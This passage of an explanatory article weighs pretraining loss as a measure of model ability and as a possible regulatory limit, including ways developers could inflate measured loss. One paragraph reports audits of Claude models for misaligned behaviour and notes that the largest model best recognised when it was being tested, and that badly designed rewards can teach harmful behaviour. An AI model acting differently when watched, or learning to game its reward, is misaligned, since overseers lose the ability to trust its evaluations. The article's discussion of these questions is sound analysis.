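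The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but a good fit doesn't show what caused the 6.9 points. Release date is a proxy for everything that improved besides the loss, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and training aimed at the benchmarks in the index. The 52% also comes from comparing a trend across all 19 models with a trend among record-setters, so it doesn't follow that better pretraining caused exactly the other 48%.

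Ivanov doubts that the estimate will apply to closed models, and Anthropic's figures give a reason for caution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet after eight months with no change in loss, a rate of about 16 points a year. Anthropic's index may not use the same units as Ivanov's. The period also included Anthropic's move to reasoning models, while Ivanov's sample starts after that move. Still, the comparison shows that gains at a fixed loss can be much faster than 6.9 points a year when developers find a new way to use the same base model.

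If the estimate did carry over, freezing the loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else, so the effect could be smaller.

### How to make a loss look worse

Developers have a reason to inflate their scores on ordinary benchmarks. A limit on loss would reverse this incentive, because a company could keep training its model for longer if the model seemed to predict text badly. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could be extremely capable.

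A developer could also use a less obvious trick, multiplying every probability by 0.9 and giving the remaining 10% to a meaningless token that never appears in the test. The loss would rise by $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$, enough to undo about eight months of OpenAI's recent progress, but anyone could recover the original model by ignoring the extra token.

An auditor could catch that, but Kaplan lists changes that might have innocent explanations, such as using a different learning-rate schedule near the end of training or a training objective other than predicting the next token. These could raise the measured loss without harming the finished model. A company would lose almost nothing by worsening its pretraining loss, because customers don't pay for a low one, but a poor score on tests of the finished product could reduce its sales.

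This objection is much weaker when nobody faces a limit. A company that wants a low loss for its own research has no reason to fake a high one, and it can't easily fake a low one on text its model wasn't trained on. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible measures, except by sabotage.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach harmful behaviour. In automated audits of four Claude models that went through the later training together, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because the largest model was also the best at recognising when it was being tested. The objection has little bearing on how well loss measures ability, but it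 shows how a measure can change the way companies train models once they have to comply with it.

### Loss as a measure of ability

Loss is probably a better measure than most benchmarks of how much a base model has learned from text. It doesn't depend on an answer key that could contain errors, and every token adds evidence. It also lacks the fixed maximum score that made MMLU and GPQA useless for comparing the best models. Loss can't fall to zero, because nobody could predict every word that people write, but its lowest possible value is unknown. As models approach that value, loss will fall by smaller amounts even if their abilities keep improving.

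These qualities make loss useful to a developer choosing training text or a model design. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge to tasks. Loss measures only the knowledge gained in pretraining. A hospital choosing between GPT-4.5 and o3 by loss would pick the model with the lower capability score.

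A particular loss also means nothing until someone compares it with other results. Pachocki could link losses below 0.8 to advances in mathematics only because people had seen what the models could do in mathematics. A lower loss might come with improvements in skills that are hard to score, such as research judgement, but someone would have to read the model's research to find out.
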